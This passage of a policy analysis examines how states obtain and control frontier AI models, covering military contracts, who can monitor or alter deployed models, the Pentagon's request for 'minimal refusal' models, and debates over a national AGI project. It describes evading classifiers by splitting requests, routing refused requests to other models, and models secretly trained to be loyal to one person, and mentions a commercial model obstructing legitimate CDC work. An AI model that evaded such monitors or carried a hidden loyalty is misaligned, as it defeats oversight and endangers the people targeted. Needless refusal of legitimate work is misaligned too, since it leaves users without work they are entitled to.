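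If a bank and an army use the same chatbot, the Act's rules protect people from the bank's use but not the army's. Verfassungsblog, a German website on constitutional law, predicts disputes over where national security ends and ordinary public security begins. It also notes that earlier European case law could lead judges to read the exclusion more narrowly.

If its government demanded unrestricted use of its AI, a European developer would probably have more than its contract to rely on, though Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, argues that it would not. Anthropic had no American AI law on its side either, and it won its case in California with arguments about free speech, fair process and procurement law. A European company could try similar arguments in its national courts, though it could not ask the EU's AI regulators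 for help.

### Mistral and Helsing

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry awarded it a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The agreement lets the armed services and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models and software. Mistral says it will fine-tune the models and that they will run on France's own infrastructure, as Marchandon of Reuters reported.

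France therefore keeps working copies and also gets the developer's help, which suits a government worried about being cut off. The ministry's AI agency, created in May 2024, oversees the agreement. Airbus (2025) says the agency exists to help France master AI and "avoid dependence on other nations". Airbus itself won a separate contract, worth up to €50 million, to put AI into French weapons and information systems.

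Helsing was founded in Munich in 2021 to work with the military, so it never had to decide whether to. It began with software that helps weapons and aircraft interpret sensor data, and later started building drones. In February 2025 it said that it would make 6,000 of its HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine and that a human operator would stay involved in all critical decisions. The same month it agreed to develop defence AI with Mistral. In June it raised €600 million in a round led by the investment firm of Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek.

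Competition with OpenAI can't explain Helsing's choices, since Helsing doesn't train frontier models. Russia's war in Ukraine explains them much better.

### Rivalry, political systems or fear of dependence?

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the capability race | Leading | Close behind | No developer among the leaders |
| State's position before the race | A customer with few powers specific to AI | Many ways to steer companies | Mainly a regulator of civilian uses |
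| Best-documented military tie | Contracts with leading developers | Army requests for models with published weights | France's agreement with Mistral |
| Public refusal by a developer | Anthropic, at a high cost | None known | None known |

The United States and China have ended up with quite different arrangements, which suggests that their rivalry is not the full explanation. US officials negotiated with leading developers, threatened one of them and had to defend themselves in court. Chinese officials had registration rules and party committees, and the PLA could download what it needed. The countries' political systems seem to explain most of the difference in methods.

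Europe poses a different problem for the race explanation, because France sought assured access without having a developer near the frontier. Europe still faces a serious military rival in Russia, so it is not a clean example of demand without rivalry. But the rivalry that matters there is an ordinary military one, and the worry about dependence is partly about relying on an ally. France set up its agency two years before Washington cut off foreign access to Fable, so the cutoff can't have been the cause.

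Rivalry with China may still explain why Washington moved so fast, and three cases can't rule it out. But they suggest that a state can want close ties with developers for several reasons, not only because of a capability race.

### When another government can cut off access

Most countries have no developer like Mistral, let alone OpenAI. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

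Almost no country can build a frontier model of its own. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of keeping up with the leaders rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A country that could just afford to match them today would need four to twelve times as much money in two years.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial remedies. A government can negotiate a guarantee of access, although the state giving it could break it in an emergency. It can run models on computers it controls, which protects the copy it already has. Countries can also pool money for shared computing, but they would have to agree on who goes first when capacity runs short.

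Models with published weights are the cheapest protection against losing access, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. They are also more capable than many officials probably assume. In July, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. By September, according to the House report, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then about five months old.

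Yet the best of these models are Chinese, so they replace dependence on Washington with a milder dependence on Beijing. The House report says that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A country that relied on Chinese models could keep the versions it had but might not get newer ones. American officials may also press allies not to use Chinese models.

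Losing access to a frontier model is a serious setback for cyber defence but rarely a disastrous one. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a government can fix without anyone's permission.

### The feedback argument

The Cairo Review warns that closer ties between the state and AI developers in either the United States or China could lead to closer ties in the other. If the Pentagon brings developers onto its classified networks, Chinese officials might conclude that American AI companies are part of a military project and tighten control over their own developers. American officials might then take that tighter control as proof of militarisation and draw their own developers even closer. This could happen even if neither government wants a military contest, because each sees its own steps as defensive.

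Decent evidence supports the American half of this argument. McFaul and Bresnick use the PLA's interest in commercial models to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* says China's quick prototyping should motivate American leaders to reform how the Pentagon buys technology. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers were copying American models' abilities, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called such accusations unfounded.

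Many of these are recommendations, however, and Washington has not always followed them. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, although the PLA's requests for American chips were already public. In a steady spiral of escalation, the administration would have tightened export controls instead.

There is less evidence about China. The Cairo Review says that Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and the presence of its engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put national security above a company's values, but it doesn't name the analysts. The research on how Chinese military writers interpreted AlphaGo supports the claim better, but it concerns a 2016 event and covers only what analysts wrote, which may not have affected policy.

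McFaul and Bresnick note that Beijing has recently told Chinese developers to use fewer foreign chips. This is probably partly a response to American export controls, so the two countries do react to each other on hardware. Any claim that Chinese officials have tightened their control of developers because of American military contracts is still an inference. They had strong reasons of their own to want that control, including censorship and industrial policy, and they had most of the tools for it before OpenAI or Anthropic signed contracts with the Pentagon.

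When a model's weights are public, analysts are more likely to mistake an army's use of the model for cooperation by its developer. An American analyst who finds DeepSeek's name in a PLA notice, for example, can easily conclude that the company is helping the army, when the army may only have downloaded the weights.

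## Who holds which controls once a state is a customer?

How a state receives a model largely determines what the state and the developer can each do with it afterwards. An army that downloads published weights needs nothing more from the developer, while one that sends its questions to the developer's servers depends on the developer every day. Most American military work on classified networks falls between these extremes. The state may use a copy of the model on a classified cloud, or a version the developer trains specially for military users.

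### Four arrangements compared

The table assumes an American developer and the US government as the customer, except that open weights could come from anywhere.

| | Developer's own service | Copy on a classified cloud | Separate military version | Open weights run by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy | The developer or its cloud company | A cloud company or contractor cleared for secret work | Usually a cleared company | The state |
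| Who can see use | The developer, unless the contract forbids it | The state, and possibly the host | The state, possibly the host, and any cleared developer staff the state lets in | The state |
| Who can change behaviour | The developer, at any time | The state through instructions and added software, the developer only by supplying a new model | The developer, to the state's order | The state, by retraining |
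| Who updates it | The developer | The developer builds a new model and the state approves it | The developer, perhaps with the state's data | The state, though it may have to wait for someone else's next release |
| What can refuse a request | The model and the developer's filters | The model, as the developer trained it | The model, but less often | The model, until the state trains the refusals out |
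| Who can shut it down | The developer, its cloud company or the state | The state or the host | The state or the host | The state |

Real contracts mix these arrangements. Claude Gov was a separate version of Claude, and it ran as a copy on classified clouds. OpenAI's model for classified networks also runs in a cloud, but OpenAI operates the safety software around it, as it would on its own service.

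### What the developer can see

Once a model is on a classified cloud, its developer may have no way of knowing how anyone uses it. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The scores might have helped a government inspector, but Anthropic could not use them to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract.

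OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines, because it runs and updates classifiers, programs that sort requests by how suspicious they look. It also has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop", though it doesn't explain how much of the traffic they see. Classifiers often can't determine a request's purpose from its text. For example, a request to summarise the movements of fifty people looks much the same whether they are suspected smugglers or journalists.

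A contract can also limit what a developer sees on its own servers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for civilian agencies, drafted such a rule in early 2026. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let a supplier's staff view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and would give the government a log of each access. This would protect citizens' records from prying employees but make it harder for the supplier to notice misuse.

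A developer's legal rights are worth little if it can't see how the customer uses its model. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach.

### Who can change the model's behaviour

A model's answers depend on its weights, the instructions that software adds to each request, and any filters around the model. Whoever runs the surrounding software can change the instructions and filters within minutes. Changing the weights takes an unlocked copy of them and people who know how to retrain a model.

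A copy on a classified cloud is the most stable of the arrangements that depend on a developer. The district court found that Claude Gov could not drift or degrade on its own, although the Pentagon had listed drift among its concerns. The tests before each new version, which Anthropic did not supervise, used prompts that resembled real work and compared the model's answers with human ones. Commanders have more reason to fear a change in the middle of an operation when they use a developer's own service, where the company can update the model or its filters at any time unless the contract restricts updates.

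Suppliers on the same classified networks differ in who controls the safety filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed in April to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Google's contract reportedly says the Pentagon shouldn't use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

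Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted by Fortune (2026). The reported terms support the criticism, because Google would have to help loosen its own filters and could not block a use that the government considered lawful.

GSA's draft for civilian agencies separated filters from weights more carefully. It barred AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but specified that this did not require anyone to retrain the model. An agency could therefore have demanded that a supplier remove a filter, but not a refusal that the model had learned in training.

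### The request for a model that rarely refuses

A state that wants to remove learned refusals needs a separate version of the model. The Intercept obtained contract papers containing evidence that the Pentagon wanted one from OpenAI. One paper listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined these as models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work.

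OpenAI says that the paper was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the paper was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the paper was not the final version. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The amendment of 27 February, which OpenAI did sign, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

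OpenAI's own account therefore confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model. There is no good evidence that OpenAI agreed to the refusal clause, although the heading suggests that some work on special models went ahead.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also just mean that the model is less likely to refuse legitimate work. An analyst translating a terrorist's bomb-making instructions, for example, needs a model that doesn't refuse because the text mentions a bomb. The commercial version of Claude had already obstructed legitimate work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

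The clause is flawed because it counts all refusals, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests a day and refuses 2,000, of which 1,990 are harmless and 10 would break the law. Removing only the mistaken refusals would cut the refusal rate from 2 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Removing every refusal would cut it to zero, a slightly better result under the contract, even though the model would now help with all ten illegal requests.

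The military already uses specially adapted models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic was the first developer to provide custom models for national security customers. Vincent spoke to officials who were using government-tuned models on the GenAI.mil portal. What the tuning changed is not public. One official complained that other software could not connect to the portal and that it could not be used inside an email inbox, but did not complain about refusals. The state's own security rules may limit a model's usefulness as much as a developer's policies do.

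Military versions of models could soon differ much more from commercial ones. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, writes that the Pentagon is discussing secure sites where companies would train models on classified data. Until now, models could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearance to access it, and tests with unclassified data would come first.

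A model that has learned classified information probably has to be classified itself, so its developer could not take it back to its own offices to study its mistakes. That would give the state more control over the model, but it would also make the state more dependent on the few cleared engineers who understood how they had trained it.

A model trained on secrets could also reveal them to people inside the government who shouldn't see them. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who has no need to read reports from covert agents on Chinese military technology. Software that fetches documents for a model can check the analyst's permissions first. Applying permissions to facts the model has learned is much harder, because no single part of the weights holds a given fact. A cautious agency might need separate versions of the model for different groups of secrets, and would have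 to keep them all up to date.

Under GSA's early draft, the government would have owned any version of a model that a supplier customised for it, while the supplier kept the underlying model. But a customised version still needs the original model to work, so without a licence to the original, the government might own adjustments it could not use.

### Making suppliers replaceable

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* makes the fullest case that a supplier can limit a state's choices without giving anyone an order. The paper describes five ways this can happen:

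- The supplier builds its own policies into the model or the terms of service.
- An update changes what the model recommends or refuses.
- The supplier withdraws the service, or gains bargaining power because it could.
- Only the supplier has the information needed to explain a failure.
- Officials gradually adapt their work to whatever the product allows.

Some of these dangers depend heavily on the arrangement. An unwanted update is a risk on a developer's own service, but the Pentagon could decline to install a new version of Claude Gov. Gradual adaptation can happen in any of the four arrangements and is the hardest to notice. For example, an officer who has learned that the model handles one kind of question badly may stop asking questions of that kind.

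The paper's remedy is a state-owned layer of software around replaceable models. The layer chooses a model for each request, puts the answer into a standard format and checks it against the state's own rules. A person must approve anything with serious consequences. The paper proposes that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

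The Pentagon would have struggled to pass that test in early 2026. Anthropic stated in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, he warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. The threat suggests that the government could not easily manage without the company.

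The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude. In its draft, GSA asked suppliers to try to provide a 30-day overlap when a major new version replaced an old one. Thirty days may be enough to test an upgrade from the same company, but not to change companies. Connecting a different model can be quick, but testing it, getting security approval and rewriting instructions that suited the old model take much longer.

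The software layer that the paper recommends should shorten this delay, though the paper offers only a conceptual argument and no experiment. The layer could also weaken safeguards, because when one model refuses a request, the state's software can pass it to another. Suppose three models each refuse a certain improper request nine times in ten, and their refusals are independent. All three would refuse about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the request would get through about 27 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent with one model. Real models probably share many of their refusals, which would make the increase smaller. The state could avoid the problem by sending refused requests to human review instead of to another model.

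Models with published weights are the only substitute that no supplier can withdraw, but procurement rules can still exclude them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI from civilian contracts. The best open models are Chinese, so a government worried about foreign influence has a reason to exclude them. But a broad exclusion of open models would leave it more dependent on companies that keep their weights private.

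*The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that national security AI will permanently diverge from commercial AI, with different data and rules that the public can't see. Training on classified data would be a step in that direction. But a complete split would make it harder for the Pentagon to switch quickly between the best commercial models, as it wants to do. Military versions seem more likely to remain branches of those models, and developers must renew these branches with each generation.

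### What the state holds over developers

Developers depend on the state too, because it buys their models, regulates them and controls the secrets that military use creates.

As a buyer, the US government can set terms for many suppliers at once, although they can resist. The early GSA draft would have given agencies a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". After companies objected, GSA revised the draft in June to limit the licence to each contract's purposes and specify that suppliers need not disclose their model weights (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), with some of the changes that industry groups had asked for (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition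 rules*, 2026). Suppliers did better here than Anthropic had with the Pentagon, perhaps because they objected together through an ordinary public consultation.

The government can use its regulatory power to restrict the same product it buys, as it did with Mythos 5 in June, and no software layer or contract protects a developer against that.

The state's control of secrets may be its least visible advantage. Officials decide which of a developer's employees get clearance and what those employees may tell their colleagues. They also learn how well a model performs in operations, while its developer may not. When a critic accuses a developer of helping with an unlawful attack, the developer may be unable to find out whether its model played a part, or to disclose the answer if it does find out.

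*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a state cannot both get the most out of private experts and fully control them, because strict control makes experts less useful and the most useful experts are the hardest to control. The four arrangements broadly fit this pattern. A developer's own service usually offers the newest model but gives the state the least control, while open weights give the state the most control over a model that may be months behind the newest.

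Johansen and Kruck developed their theory by studying American policy on autonomous weapons. They expect fast technological change to make states leave companies alone, and strong rivalry to make states build their own capacity. When both pressures are strong, they predict strict, binding rules with penalties. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 partly fits this prediction. The penalty was severe, but it came from a contract dispute rather than settled rules. The state worked closely with other suppliers, including by placing company engineers in military commands, which the theory associates with milder pressures. The theory's more useful prediction may be that no arrangement satisfies the state for long, because each one requires the state to give up something it wants.

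### One request through four arrangements

Suppose a defence agency buys phone-location records on two million Americans from a data broker. It asks a model to find everyone who attended a political rally and to write a profile of each person. The agency's lawyers have decided this is legal. They could have stopped it, and so could the agency's leaders, an inspector general or a court, whichever model the agency uses. The arrangements differ in whether anyone outside the government could also stop it.

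**The developer's own service** offers the most chances to intervene. OpenAI's Pentagon terms, if they applied, would forbid deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. A classifier might flag a request for such tracking. The agency could split the work into two million small requests that each look harmless, but OpenAI might notice so many similar ones. Its staff could then investigate, and the company could end the contract.

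The agency's lawyers might reply that the terms forbid only "intentional" domestic surveillance, and that this did not qualify. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word was "the get out of jail free card". If the work was classified, OpenAI's staff could not legally describe it publicly. Outsiders might learn that OpenAI had cancelled a contract, but not why.

**A copy on a classified cloud** leaves the developer with almost no control. Anthropic's contract terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans, but nobody at the company would have seen this request. The model might refuse, but the analyst could then reword the request or split it up. Claude Gov's monitor might record a high risk score, and a government inspector who read the logs could act on it. The cloud company might notice heavy use, but its cleared staff would be under the same secrecy rules. The public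 would probably hear about it only through a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation by Congress.

**With a separate military version**, the developer's best chance to prevent the model from profiling Americans comes earlier, before delivery. The company could insist that the model keep refusing such requests, and could test whether it does. If the company instead agreed to remove those refusals, the finished model would carry out the request. Engineers working alongside the military might still notice and complain to their employer, if their clearance covered the project. The contract could reveal what the company had agreed to, but a reader might learn little from it, as the blacked-out section on Mission Models shows. The Pentagon's request for minimal refusals became public only because a news outlet sued and officials apparently released the wrong document.

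**If the state runs an open-weight model itself**, no supplier can object. If the model refused, the agency's engineers could retrain it or choose another. The developer might not even know the agency had downloaded its model. The data broker would know it had sold the records, but not what the agency had done with them. Only people inside the government, or a court or congressional committee that found out, could stop the work.

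## Would more state control be safer?

Some people who distrust private control of AI want the US government to build the most powerful systems in one national project. Their proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. Critics expect such a project to give too much power to a few people and to make China race harder. Others would leave development to companies but have allied governments share control, or have Congress set limits that bind everyone.

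### The case for a national project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gave the idea official backing. The commission advises Congress, and all 12 of its members voted for the report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of the Defense Production Act's two priority ratings, so that orders for them would be filled before almost all others. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the recommendation would not require the companies to merge or hand over their weights, and it contains no safety conditions.

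Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further the same year in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He also expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

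He thinks the risk of theft is enough to justify the project, because no company could hold off Chinese intelligence without the state's vetting, monitoring and guarded data centres. He also worries about competition among Western developers. A careful leader may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but that only works if the others slow down too.

His last argument is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, leaving it with a chief executive is like giving Elon Musk command of the nuclear arsenal. He writes that courts, elections and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, while developers' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

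By December 2026 US officials were reviewing unreleased models, but there was no sign of a merger and Trump had ruled out nationalising the leading developers. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, but so far the government has become deeply involved without centralising anything, and he did not think that would be enough.

### Would the secrets be safer?

The threat of theft is serious. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes every American frontier lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports similar warnings to Congress, along with cautions against broad anti-China measures. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no developer in 2024 met even the third of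 RAND's five security levels, which is roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs.

This is a good argument for state help with security, but a weaker one for a state project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target and still employ thousands of people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe. The government's record on security is mixed. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and in 2015 the government's personnel office discovered that hackers had taken the records of about 22 million people, a theft that officials linked to China.

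Guarding the weights also doesn't stop people from copying a model's capabilities through ordinary use. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A national project could slow this by keeping its best model from the public, but then American hospitals and software companies couldn't use it either.

### Would there be fewer racers?

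Merging OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business would turn five large American developers into one but wouldn't change the number in China. The government would also have to stop anyone else from training a frontier model, including researchers who left the project to start a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that officials might do this by using the Defense Production Act to take up the necessary computing power, but says it is doubtful that they could without Congress. The commission's plan wouldn't reduce the number of competitors, since it would pay the existing companies to go faster.

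Some rivalry would survive inside a state-run project. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

Still, a merger could solve a problem that the companies admit they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." A single project could slow all of its teams at once, which none of the three could do to the others. But Amodei also said that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and a national project would face the same limit.

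Safety depends on how long the leader can pause before a rival catches up, which the number of racers only partly determines. Suppose the best American developer is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. It can pause for two months, while a merged American project could pause for eight. But if moving staff and getting clearances delays the project by three months, and China responds with a merger that gains it four, the American project can pause for only one month. If pooling chips instead gains the United States three months and China doesn't respond, the project can pause for eleven.

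These numbers are invented, but they show why China's response matters most. Forethought's best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, which would cancel most of the benefit. Forethought admits this could be wrong, for instance if China lacks the chips to compete. That is plausible, since American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. But Beijing already has many ways to steer its developers and could probably merge them faster than Washington could merge its own.

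A bigger lead might not produce a pause anyway, because politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain why it had stopped.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a national race using its supporters' own assumptions. Those supporters believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If so, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres before it finished. Secrecy poses a further dilemma, because rivals can keep up if their spies get in but have more reason to use force if they can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, more likely to turn into war.

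If an AI could give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's, and the sudden jump in ability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above 1/9.

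That low threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, p would have to be above 0.5. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race whatever the other did. So the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about whether a country could win the race without a war or a loss of control, and nobody has good evidence about that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also finds that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

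Restraint also requires each side to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Hastings-Woodhouse is less hopeful, since inspectors at a data centre could not tell from physical evidence whether its chips had done permitted or forbidden work. Events in 2026 support her doubts, because Mythos, the model that spy agencies wanted most, came from a company that sells closely related models to the public.

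Private races also carry a risk of war. If Beijing believed that Google was months away from a decisive weapon, Google's private ownership would hardly reassure it. A national project adds a public declaration of intent and a few large sites that an enemy could attack all at once.

### Who can remove, watch or refuse them?

A national project would move decisions from company executives to the president and the agencies under him. Congress could limit either group, but it isn't organised to run an AI developer.

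| | Company executives | The president and agencies | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them | Directors and shareholders, unless the executive controls the votes | Voters every four years, or Congress by impeachment. The president can dismiss most senior officials | Voters every two or six years, or two-thirds of a member's own chamber |
| Who can see what they do | Staff, directors, auditors and, in part, customers | Inspectors general, judges and congressional committees, as far as secrecy rules allow | Nearly everyone for laws and votes, few people for intelligence hearings |
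| Who can refuse an order | Employees, who can quit, and suppliers | Soldiers given a clearly illegal order, officials willing to resign, and contractors | Nobody takes operational orders from it. Presidents can veto its bills, and courts can strike down its laws |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, so the other shareholders cannot remove them. The Senate has never convicted an impeached president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate agencies from within.

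OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman shows how much power staff can have. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Staff could also use that power against an executive, but they would have less of it in a national project. They would have no American competitor to join, and secrecy rules would stop them from explaining publicly why they had resigned.

Government control would bring elections, courts and a constitution, which no company has. But voters can't judge a government project they don't know about. Neither the vice president nor most members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials of a government AI project.

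### AI and the seizure of power

Anyone who seizes a country normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, analysts and engineers, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Forethought describes two ways that a single AI project would make it easier for its leaders to seize power. They could keep the most advanced model for themselves, since no competitor would be pushing them to sell it. They could also secretly train the model to be loyal to one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Few people outside a monopoly would have the skill to detect such a loyalty, whereas rival companies have experts who could detect it and a motive to expose it.

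Part of the remedy is a model that refuses illegal orders, as a soldier should. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. The Pentagon has requested models that rarely refuse, which may work against this. The remedy also has a difficulty, because whoever decides what a model refuses has power over the people who use it.

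Aschenbrenner replies that private control is just as dangerous. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them.

A company executive would find it somewhat harder to stage a coup than a president, who would already control the army and police. The government could also cut off the company's power supply if it noticed the plot in time. But a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model it sold to the Pentagon, and tests before installation might miss it. Having several competing suppliers would make that loyalty harder to exploit, as long as the military didn't depend on one of them for everything.

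Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they stress their uncertainty. They reach this view partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a much greater concentration of power in return for a slower race. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the worries about centralisation, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to keep safety standards high.

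### Safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a government AI project less dangerous if one goes ahead. She takes no position on whether AI development should be centralised.

| Feature | How it would work | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report at fixed intervals, as computing grows and when a listed ability appears. Dissenters can stay anonymous | Leaders learning of a danger too late |
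| Pauses | Any technical worker can halt training, and longer halts need senior approval | Work continuing after a warning |
| Board | Civilian experts, with powers set by Congress, approve larger training runs and new internal uses | Project leaders overruling safety concerns |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety methods, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | Safety teams judging their own work |
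| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts outside the building teams track rivals and plan for war threats, theft or a coup | A race based on false fears |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Having to race because nobody can check an agreement |
| Limits on automated research | The board caps how much AI may speed up AI development | Research outrunning human supervision |

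Some of these proposals have good precedents. The emergency channel would copy a warning system from 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The right to halt training resembles the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the line. Someone could use this right for sabotage, so a halt of more than an hour or so would need approval from above.

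The strictest rule would require teams to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next step. They would have to do this before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before giving the model new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so following the rule would delay AGI. A government that had set up the project to win a race might well drop the rule instead.

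The board would also be less independent than it sounds. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies the board is modeled on. The plan for responding to an internal coup includes little more than emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

Congress could impose most of these features on private companies. The main advantage of a single project is that it could set one threshold for pausing without a less careful American rival undercutting it. A law that bound every American developer to the same threshold would achieve much the same thing.

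### Partnerships and partial centralisation

Belfield proposes that allied governments and companies form a US-led partnership to train frontier models at a few well-guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. The incentive to join would be access to advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

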